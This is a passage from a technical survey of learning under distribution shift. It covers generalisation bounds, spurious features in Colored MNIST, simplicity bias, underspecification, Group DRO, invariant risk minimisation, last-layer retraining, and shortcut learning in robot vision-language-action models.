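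The learner sees the same data in both cases. Whatever it answers on the test inputs, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. More data of the same kind would not help. The cases differ only in $\lambda$, which is zero in one and nearly 1 in the other.

A small $\lambda$ is not enough either. In a second example, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and test inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The training label is 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which gets 10% of the training inputs wrong. Reweighting counts only the training examples above 0.9, all labeled 1, so it moves the threshold to 1.

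| True labels of the test inputs | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 100% | 0% |
| All 0 | 0% | 100% |

$\lambda$ is 0.2 in the first row and 0.1 in the second, and narrowing the test range can make it arbitrarily small. As stated, the second row violates covariate shift, but the assumption holds if, above 0.9, odd-numbered points are used for training and even-numbered points for testing. So reweighting can make a model much better or much worse, and the labelled training data and unlabelled test data are not enough to tell which.

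By the bound, small $D$ and small $\lambda$ together are enough, but neither is enough alone, even if covariate shift is also assumed. The difficulty in the examples remains when every input missing from training is given a tiny probability there, so it does not depend on a complete lack of overlap. Images have the same problem, because two samples of photographs almost never share a photograph, and the data therefore cannot show whether the correct label for a given photograph has changed.

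Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even under very strong assumptions about the two distributions and when a small class contains a perfect rule for the test distribution. They also found that in some settings most of the data can be unlabelled test inputs, with no more labelled examples than ordinary learning needs.

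These theorems describe the worst case. Few real problems have labels that alternate between neighbouring points, and a guarantee might be possible if similar inputs tend to have similar labels.

### Inputs outside the training support

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use distance in this way. They began with a flaw in some newer bounds, which replace $\lambda$ with a direct measure of concept shift such as

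$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\big|g_P(x)-g_Q(x)\big|,$$

where $g_P(x)$ and $g_Q(x)$ are the probabilities of the label 1 for input $x$ in training and in testing.

This average has no definite value if the test distribution produces inputs that the training distribution never does. Suppose the training distribution contains only adults and 20% of the test patients are children. For a child's scan, $g_P(x)$ is the probability of pneumonia given an event that has probability zero. It can be set to any value from 0 to 1 without changing the training distribution, so whether the rule has changed for children is undefined. The value chosen can change the measured concept shift by as much as 0.2.

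Chen and Xia's repair is to compare each test input with training inputs near it. They find these pairs by optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. A transport plan $\gamma$ is a joint distribution over pairs $(x,x')$, with $x$ from training and $x'$ from testing. The covariate shift is the cost of the cheapest plan $\gamma^*$, and the concept shift is the average difference in labels within its pairs:

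$$S_{\text{cov}}=\min_\gamma\big\{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\rho(x,x')]+\beta H(\gamma)\big\},\qquad S_{\text{con}}=\mathbb{E}_{\gamma^*}\big[W_1\big(P(y\mid x),\,Q(y\mid x')\big)\big].$$

Here $\rho(x,x')$ is the distance between two inputs, no longer a weight ratio. $W_1$ is the distance between two distributions of labels, or between the labels themselves if each input has only one. The term $\beta H(\gamma)$ is a small penalty on plans that match inputs too rigidly, and it makes the optimal plan unique. Each input in a pair is one that its own distribution can produce, so the labels are always defined.

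The bound is

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+L_fL'_\ell\,S_{\text{cov}}+L_\ell\,S_{\text{con}}.$$

It assumes that the network and the loss are Lipschitz. Moving an input by a distance $r$ then changes the network's output by at most $L_f r$, and the loss changes by at most $L'_\ell$ per unit of change in the output and $L_\ell$ per unit of change in the label. To prove the bound, one adds the largest changes in loss that the differences in input and label can cause between the training and test members of each pair, then averages over the plan.

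When the loss is the absolute difference between output and label, $L_\ell$ and $L'_\ell$ are both 1. If the training error is 0.10, $L_f$ is 2, the covariate shift is 0.05 and the concept shift is 0.03, the test error is at most $0.10 + 2 \times 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.23$. With $L_f=1{,}000$, the covariate shift term alone would be 50. Large networks can have very steep slopes that are hard to calculate, so Chen and Xia suggest treating the features that enter the last layer as the inputs and the last layer as the network.

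Their concept shift can be positive even when the rule is the same in training and test. Suppose the right answer is always $y=x$, all training inputs are 0 and all test inputs are 1. The paired labels differ by 1, so the concept shift is 1. In the example with odd and even points, the concept shift is 1 if the test labels are all 1, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

Estimating the covariate shift is difficult when inputs have many dimensions, because even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. The distance between them shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia split each sample in two, measure the distance between the halves, and use it to correct the estimate. They prove that their estimator converges, but not how many examples it needs. They therefore compute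 only an estimate of the bound, and they do not state the probability that it is high enough.

They tried it on three real tasks:

- **Enzymes.** A Kaggle competition asked for the temperatures at which mutated enzymes lose their structure, with 9,000 mutations in 180 families. Chen and Xia trained a three-layer network on 60 families and treated each of the other 120 as a separate test distribution. The estimated bounds mostly lay just above the measured errors, and concept shift accounted for much of the failure on new families.
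- **ColoredMNIST.** In this set of 70,000 handwritten digits, the colours change between training and testing. The bound followed the test error closely as training went on.
- **PACS.** These 9,991 pictures of objects come in different styles. With a ResNet-50 the bound was much looser, although it still rose and fell with the test error.

Estimating the concept shift required labelled examples from the test distribution. Anyone with enough of those can measure the test error directly and get a tighter bound from Hoeffding's inequality. But the new bound separates the effect of unfamiliar inputs from the effect of different labels, which could help engineers decide what to fix.

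### Rules that use few features

Distance is a poor guide if most of what changes is irrelevant. Aaronson and colleagues consider a network trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. Let $a$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $b$ be 0 if that pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The intended rule outputs $a$. Another rule outputs $a\oplus b$, the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. This rule fits the training photographs equally well and is nearly as easy for a network to represent, but it labels every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat when that pixel is yellow.

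The divergence bound cannot rule out this failure, although nobody expects it from a real network. If every test photograph has a yellow pixel, the two rules disagree on all of them despite never disagreeing in training, so $D$ is 1 for any class that contains both. Aaronson and colleagues say that the condition for a useful divergence bound is almost never satisfied in the cases people care about.

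The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem in 1946. In Aaronson and colleagues' version, an object is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030, and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue until then and green afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far supports the claim that emeralds are grue as much as it supports the claim that they are green. Goodman answered the objection that grue is needlessly complicated by arguing that complexity depends on the language. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" complicated, since they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen from then on.

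Aaronson and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that the world is already divided into features, such as the kind of stone and the date. A rule is $k$-sparse if it uses at most $k$ features. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses one feature, the kind of stone, while the grue rule also uses the date. This approach identifies what has to be assumed, but it does not fully answer Goodman, because the grue rule would be sparser for a learner that received "grue or bleen" as an input.

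Their main theorem concerns a true rule $g$ and a learned rule $f$, each of which uses at most $k$ of $n$ features. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the permitted rules on any fixed set of $k$ features. With

$$m\ge C\,\frac{d+k\ln n}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

training examples, where $C$ is a constant, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every permitted $k$-sparse rule that fits the training set has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features that $f$ or $g$ uses. All the other features can change in any way.

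This holds because whether $f$ and $g$ agree on an input depends only on the features they use. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and testing, the two rules disagree equally often in both, and ordinary learning theory bounds how often they disagree in training.

Not knowing which features matter adds little to the number of examples needed, because $n$ appears only in a logarithm. For $k=2$ and 1,000 yes-or-no features, there are about 500,000 pairs with 16 possible rules each, so about 8 million rules at most. A rule with an error above 1% fits all $m$ examples with a probability of at most $0.99^m$. About 1,900 examples are enough to be 95% sure that no such rule fits them all. With a million features, about 3,300 are enough.

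Those 8 million rules include the XOR of every pair, so matching the distributions on the true rule's features is not enough. Suppose the right answer is $x_1$, and $x_2$ is 0 throughout training. The rule $x_1\oplus x_2$ then fits every example. If $x_2$ is 1 throughout testing, this rule is always wrong, even though the distribution of $x_1$ has not changed. The theorem still holds for this rule, but covers only test distributions in which $x_2$ remains 0. Rules that fit the same training set can therefore have guarantees for different test distributions.

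Aaronson and colleagues also allow for partial overlap. If the weight ratio on the relevant features is at least $r$, the number of examples grows by a factor of slightly more than $1/r$. If no rule is perfect, the bound for the rule with the lowest training error becomes

$$R_Q(f)\le\frac{\text{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\varepsilon,$$

where opt is the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves under the training distribution. With opt at 2%, $\lambda$ at 5% and $r=0.5$, the test error is at most 14% plus $\varepsilon$. This version needs more data, in proportion to $1/(r\varepsilon)^2$, and relies on the same unknown $\lambda$ as before, except that the relevant rule must now be sparse.

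A neural network's first layer mixes its inputs, so few networks are sparse in terms of pixels. A second version of the theorem covers rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, though the number of examples needed can then grow in proportion to $n$. Neither version shows that gradient descent finds such a rule, and finding the relevant sums is an open problem.

Aaronson and colleagues tested the general idea on American census data. They trained a simple linear classifier on 81,451 people in California to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on 58,797 people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, many of them not obviously relevant, and a penalty on the weights controlled how many the classifier used. The accuracies are averages over the two income groups.

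| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The drop in the last row does not show up in the Californian test. Around the point where accuracy in Texas peaked, the classifier began to use columns whose distributions differed more between the states. But sparsity may not fully explain the drop. Accuracy in Texas fell from 82.9% to 77.3% while the number of columns used rose only from 672 to 702. A weaker penalty also allows larger weights, which could have caused some of the drop. The experiment also does not check the theorem's condition, because Aaronson and colleagues compared columns one at a time and nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

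### Which assumptions a user can check

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) defines a learner that receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, then either refuses to answer or produces a classifier with a guarantee for the test distribution. The learner must produce a classifier with high probability when the training and test inputs have the same distribution, so it cannot always refuse.

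Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first efficient methods of this kind for neural networks that predict numbers. In outline, the method builds features from both samples and accepts only if those features vary in nearly the same way in each. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth S-shaped units, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and well behaved. For more general networks, the running time can grow exponentially as the permitted extra error $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

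The method assumes almost nothing about the test inputs, but its guarantee of opt + $\lambda$ + $\varepsilon$ still includes the unknown $\lambda$. Errors here are measured as the square root of the average squared error. The learner may also refuse when a shift is harmless, as with the yellow pixel, because it is guaranteed to accept only when nothing about the inputs has changed.

The same division between inputs and labels runs through all the guarantees:

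| Guarantee | What must be true of the test distribution | What unlabelled test inputs can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Same right answers, and inputs that also occur in training | The weights, given enough data, but not the answers |
| Divergence bound | Small $D$ and small $\lambda$ | $D$, but not $\lambda$ |
| Optimal-transport bound | Paired inputs and their labels are close | The distance between inputs, but not between labels |
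| Sparsity theorem | Same true rule, and a match on the features that either rule uses | A match on the learned rule's features, but not on the true rule's |
| Testable learning | Small $\lambda$ | That the inputs are similar enough for the guarantee to hold |

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, used CIFAR-10 training data to calculate many measures of trained networks, then compared these with how much accuracy the networks lost on corrupted test images. Measures that predicted the ordinary generalisation gap did not reliably predict this drop in accuracy, and no family of measures was reliable in every setting.

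Ben-David, Luu and colleagues ask for "user friendly" assumptions, meaning ones that an expert in the field could check. A radiologist may well know whether pneumonia looks the same in two hospitals, but is unlikely to have a view on the joint error of a class of networks. The sparsity condition is closer to this, since a doctor can often say which features should matter, though it is much harder to establish which ones a deep network uses.

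A user who can label a few hundred random test examples needs none of these assumptions.

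## How networks come to rely on spurious features

The sparsity theorem applies only if the test distribution leaves unchanged the features that a rule uses, so a network's accuracy after a shift depends on which features it learned to use. A core feature is a property of the input that determines the right answer in every setting of interest. A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a training set of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can label nearly all of these photographs correctly by the colour of the ground, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach.

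### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues also built a small task in which they controlled every probability. They gave MNIST's handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and those from 5 to 9 the other, then reversed a quarter of the labels at random. Finally, they coloured each image red or green to match its label, but gave some images the opposite colour. The share of these exceptions varied by environment, their term for a data source with its own distribution. It was 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

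The digit's shape is the core feature, and a rule based on it is right 75% of the time in both training and testing. A rule based on colour is right 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing.

| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shape rule | 75% | 75% |
| Colour rule | 85% | 10% |
| Network after standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Same network, trained and tested on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

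The network relied mostly on colour. Its training accuracy exceeded the roughly 85% achievable from shape and colour together, so it had probably memorised some individual images as well.

A model with two weights shows why training favours colour. Let $s$ be +1 or −1 according to the label that the shape suggests, and let $c$ be the same for colour. The model outputs $w_s s+w_c c$, and both weights start at zero. A small increase in $w_c$ lowers the cross-entropy loss on the 85% of training images whose colour matches the label and raises it by the same amount on the other 15%. The average loss therefore falls in proportion to 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.70. Shape matches the label on 75% of images, so the corresponding figure is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.50. The first gradient step therefore increases both weights, but it increases $w_c$ 1.4 times as much as $w_s$. Any feature that matches the label more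 than half the time gets a positive weight at this step, whether or not the match will hold on new data.

The average loss is lowest at

$$w_s=\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}\approx1.10,\qquad w_c=\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx1.73.$$

When shape and colour disagree, the label matches the colour more often, so the best possible model for the training data gives the same answers as the colour rule. More data from the same two environments would not change this. On held-out data from those environments, the colour rule would still be more accurate, at 85% compared with 75% for shape.

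### Simplicity bias

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape does. But networks can ignore a core feature even when it predicts the labels as well as a spurious one, because gradient descent tends to fit easily learned features first and may never learn the others. This tendency is called simplicity bias. A closely related tendency to learn simple rules helps networks do well on new data from the training distribution.

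Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained four standard image networks on images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. The photographs alone were enough for a network to reach 95.4% accuracy, but all four networks reached 100% on the joined images and used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs among the test images left the networks' scores almost unchanged, while shuffling the digits scrambled them.

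In another experiment, the simple feature was the worse predictor. Each input had 50 coordinates. One predicted the label with 95% accuracy using a single threshold, while each of the others predicted it perfectly but required six thresholds. The networks reached 100% test accuracy without the simple coordinate, but when it was included they used nothing else and their accuracy fell to about 95%, even though there was no distribution shift.

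The cross-entropy loss helps to explain why learning stops at the easy feature. Let $m$ be the network's margin on a training example. The strength with which the example pushes on the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At the start, the margin $m is about 0 and the strength is 0.5. Once the easy feature has raised $m$ to 5, the strength is about 0.0067, roughly 75 times smaller. The gradient on the weights for the core feature shrinks by the same factor, although the network has learned nothing about that feature yet. Examples that the easy feature gets wrong still produce large gradients, but a large network can memorise them if there are few of them.

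*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves this effect for two-class problems in very wide networks whose features stay fixed. If two features are coupled, strengthening the dominant one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The linear networks of Saxe and colleagues behaved differently because they minimised squared error, under which each pattern developed almost independently.

The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights:

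$$\sum_i\ln\big(1+e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f(x_i)^2.$$

The penalty keeps the margins small, so examples continue to change the weights for other features. On Colored MNIST this raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, without any information about environments. The network still learned the colour feature. Its accuracy on blank coloured images was only 9.4%, the same as with standard training, but it was less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. However, the experiment's settings were chosen using the test environment, which is impossible for a shift that has not happened yet.

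How often a feature appears also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which a simplified network learns the spurious feature faster early in training:

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c.$$

Here $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. If the spurious feature matches the label in 95% of examples, it needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature.

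Simplicity may not be the real cause. Refinetti and colleagues found in 2023 that networks first learn the differences between the class averages, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Belrose and colleagues extended the finding to real data in 2024. But *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), which reviews this work, points out that networks might just favour patterns that occur often, and that these might happen to be simple in natural data.

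The bias toward dominant features can also help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, an optimiser that learns features at more even rates, on images of digits with a spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

Training several networks and combining their answers did not solve the problem in Shah and colleagues' experiments, because all the networks relied on the same simple feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, instead trained each new network on features that the earlier ones had not used, which made the combination more robust to random noise. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a training method that gets networks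 to use the photographs as well as the digits in Shah and colleagues' task.

### Underspecification

The features a network uses sometimes depend on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks with equally good held-out scores. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights. They tested all 50 networks on ordinary images and on severely altered ones.

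| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

A network two standard deviations above the average would classify about 24.5% of pixelated images correctly, and a network two standard deviations below it about 15%. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. Pairs of networks gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary images, but on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

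A larger network, first trained on a separate collection of about 300 million images, correctly classified 86.2% of ordinary images and 55.5% of pixelated ones. Its copies varied less on pixelated images than copies of the smaller network did, but more on images with altered contrast, where the standard deviation was 1.9 points. D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medicine and language. Ten eye-disease classifiers that differed only in their seeds varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. The seed also affected how much versions of the language model BERT relied on gender stereotypes.

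These failures differ from the one in Colored MNIST, where the spurious feature improves accuracy on the training distribution, so a network has to give up some of that accuracy to become robust. D'Amour and colleagues mention a similar case in which a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. In an underspecified problem, some networks with the same held-out accuracy use better features, so a network can be robust without losing that accuracy. But engineers can't identify those networks from the held-out score, so they have to test for the behaviour they want.

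### Training for the worst group

A network can have a low average loss and still fail on small groups. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has 162,000 training images, and only 1,387 of them, or 0.85%, show blond men. A network that learns to tell blond hair from dark hair can use gender as a shortcut. If it misclassifies 60% of the blond men, the average error rises by only about half a percentage point.

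Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ R_g(f),$$

where $R_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. During training, the computer tracks each group's loss and gives more weight to the groups where it is high. It therefore needs to know which group every training example belongs to. The results on CelebA come from *Gradient Starvation*:

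| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 91.6% | 83.2% |
| Group DRO | 91.8% | 87.8% |

Group DRO more than doubled accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy by about three points. Spectral decoupling performed nearly as well without using group labels in its objective, although it had four settings to tune.

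Whether minimising worst-group error helps depends heavily on how the groups are chosen. If the groups in Colored MNIST are the two training environments, the colour rule has a worst-group error of 20% and the shape rule 25%, so the method still selects colour. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst environment's loss amounts to minimising some weighted average of the losses. Colour is at least 80% accurate under any weighting of these two environments.

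If each combination of label and colour is a group, the colour rule is wrong about every image in the groups where colour is misleading, while the shape rule has an error of 25% in every group. Minimising the worst group's error therefore favours the shape rule, but this requires someone to have identified colour as the problem and recorded it for each image. Like importance weighting, the objective stops being useful once a network fits every training example, so engineers combine it with strong weight decay or stop training early.

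Group DRO also cannot help with differences nobody has recorded. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can do worse on some groups even when the groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut, because the examples in those groups are harder for the network to learn.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues' own remedy, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), uses differences between environments to work out which features to drop. It divides the network into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. The objective is

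$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment. For example, with labels of +1 and −1 and squared error, the best prediction from colour alone is ±0.6 where colour is right 80% of the time and ±0.8 where it is right 90% of the time. No single classifier based on colour is best in both environments, so the representation has to drop colour. The best prediction from shape is ±0.5 in both, so it can keep shape.

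Practitioners can use invariant risk minimization (IRM) without identifying the spurious feature, but they need training data divided into environments across which the spurious correlation varies and the core one does not.

The exact problem is too hard to solve for a deep network, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues minimised

$$\sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

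$\Phi$ is the whole network, $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is zero in an environment if no small rescaling of the output would reduce the loss there. On Colored MNIST, this version reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in testing, close to the results on grey images.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that this comparison had favoured IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues had tried many random settings and kept the network with the best score, which included performance on the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues used squared error and chose the IRM network by its training objective instead, it did notably worse on the test environment than a model that always outputs zero. IRM still did better than standard training over the whole range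 of settings.

They also proved that the practical version can fail even with unlimited data. In their example, shape predicts the correct answer 90% of the time in every environment, while colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in testing. The table reports half the average squared error.

| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
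|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM, very large $\lambda$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always output zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version depends on colour even more than standard training does. Suppose that when shape suggests the label +1, the model outputs $a$ if colour suggests the same label and $b$ if it doesn't. The signs are reversed when shape suggests −1. The penalty is zero in every environment if $a=b=0.8$, in which case the model ignores colour. It is also zero in every environment if $a\approx0.956$ and $b\approx0.294$, where the output depends on colour. The second solution has the lower training loss, so minimising the objective leads to it. Adding environments with similar colour correlations would not help, because the penalty stays zero however often colour matches the label.

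In this example, all three trained models give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained actual networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, practical IRM did about as well as standard training.

They also found that a set of environments may allow several invariant rules, and the one that does best in training may do worse elsewhere. Small sampling errors can remove every useful solution. In one case, when the colour and shape probabilities in three environments changed by no more than about half a percentage point, the strict form of practical IRM went from a good invariant rule to always outputting zero.

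Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that the performance of invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fall dramatically when the spurious correlation is very strong. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM did no better than standard training on another coloured version of MNIST, although a network trained on grey images worked perfectly.

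Before 2021, researchers had usually tested methods for handling unfamiliar environments with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) introduced DomainBed, a common set of tests, and found that carefully tuned standard training beat the best published results on average, even when the comparison used the best competitor for each dataset. That result concerns image classifiers and methods available at the time, but it made well-tuned standard training the baseline that later methods should beat, with settings chosen without access to the test distribution.

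### Retraining the last layer

A cheaper remedy assumes that the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. Engineers train a network in the usual way, keep all its layers except the last, and fit a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label:

$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(w\cdot\Phi(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad \Phi\ \text{fixed}.$$

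In the two-weight model of Colored MNIST, standard training gives shape a weight of 1.10 and colour a weight of 1.73. Refitting the weights on new examples where colour matches the label only half the time reduces the colour weight to $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$, leaves the shape weight at 1.10, and raises test accuracy from 10% to 75%. In a ResNet-50, 2,048 features enter the last layer, so retraining only that layer for a two-class problem means fitting about 2,000 weights instead of more than 20 million.

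The method needs group labels, or some other way to build the balanced set, but only for a small number of examples. It cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers have discarded, so it could fail on networks like those of Shah and colleagues. Their outputs ignored the photographs completely, though the hidden layers might still have contained some information about them.

### Broader data

Engineers can also keep the usual objective and collect data from more sources:

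$$\min_f\ \sum_e q_e R_e(f),$$

where $q_e$ is the share of examples from environment $e$. Suppose Colored MNIST had a third training environment, as large as the others, in which colour was right only 10% of the time. Its average accuracy would be (80% + 90% + 10%)/3, or 60%. The best weight for colour would fall to 0.41, well below shape's 1.10, and the network would no longer need group or environment labels to choose shape. Someone still has to find sources in which the spurious correlation is weak or reversed.

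More data from the same sources may help or harm. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which feature a network will use by treating training as compression. With $N$ examples, an ideal learner chooses the model $p$ that minimises

$$L(p)+N\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*_x\,\|\,p_x)\big].$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The second is the number of extra bits needed to describe the labels because the model's probabilities $p_x$ differ from the true ones $p^*_x$. If a shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a colour rule but saves 0.1 bits per example, it is the better choice when there are more than 10,000 examples.

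Marty and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST in which every image also carried a watermark from a set specific to its environment. When shape was a better predictor than colour, networks used colour at first and switched to shape as the training set grew. When the watermarks were the best predictors, networks used shape with a moderate amount of data. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which were harder to learn and would be useless in a new environment.

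The predicted and observed sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. This is strong evidence for the theory on a task with clearly separate features. However, real features often overlap, and the networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts. The theory also suggests why earlier training on varied data can help. If a network already contains much of what it needs to recognise the core feature, it needs fewer new examples to start using that feature.

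### Robot policies

Large pretrained models still learn shortcuts. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Engineers usually build them from models pretrained on images and text, then train them on recordings of robots. Because the recordings come from a limited number of places, many tasks always appear with the same camera position or background.

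*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and on LIBERO-Plus, which changes what the robot sees. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Model | Original | Camera | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
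| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.5 | 1.8 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 |
| Kim and colleagues' base model with varied data | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 |
| Their full method | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 |

When a model succeeds less often from a new camera angle, it may be relying on a shortcut, or it may have more trouble locating objects. To distinguish these explanations, Kim and colleagues trained models on one group of tasks always seen from the left and another always seen from the right, then swapped the views in testing. The base model never completed the task it had been told to do. It scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how often a model instead performs the task associated with the view. It could evidently still control the arm, but it was choosing the task by camera position.

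As a remedy, they first trained a separate network on short video clips. They varied the viewpoint, background, camera and image quality of each clip, and trained the network to give every version nearly the same internal description. They then trained the robot model to predict this network's description of the next few frames and to use the prediction when choosing its movements. In the swapped-view test, success rose from 0 to 58% and the shortcut score fell to 0.05.

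The base model trained on the same altered recordings averaged 38.2% across the four kinds of change, compared with 69.1% for the full method, so varied data alone was not enough. OpenVLA-OFT still did better than the full method under new lighting and backgrounds, and much better on the original tasks. Training also covered the same broad kinds of change that LIBERO-Plus tests, so the results are weaker evidence of how the method handles changes that nobody anticipated.

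### When a correlation is harmless

One objection to this line of research is that all learning from examples uses correlations, and a correlation that holds everywhere does no harm. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, trained networks on coloured digits with several strengths of correlation between colour and label. Accuracy stayed above 95% when the correlation was the same in testing, and fell sharply when it was not.

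Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Colour in Colored MNIST is therefore spurious only because the test environment differs. If colour were still right 85% of the time there, a network that used only shape would lose ten percentage points of accuracy and gain nothing. We cannot tell from the training data alone whether a correlation will hold, which is why the remedies need group labels, several environments or data from new sources.

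*Gradient Starvation* discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network trained on the book can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. Following the arrows is harmless as long as they are present and correct. But a network that has learned to follow them has almost no training error left from which to learn chess, so it will have no other way to choose a good move when the arrows are missing.

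## What networks output far from their training data

A network computes an output for every input, so one that has learned to follow red arrows still outputs a move when the page has no red arrows. The training examples constrain the output only for inputs near them. For inputs further away, the output depends on the architecture and the weights training happened to produce.

### Straight lines outside the data

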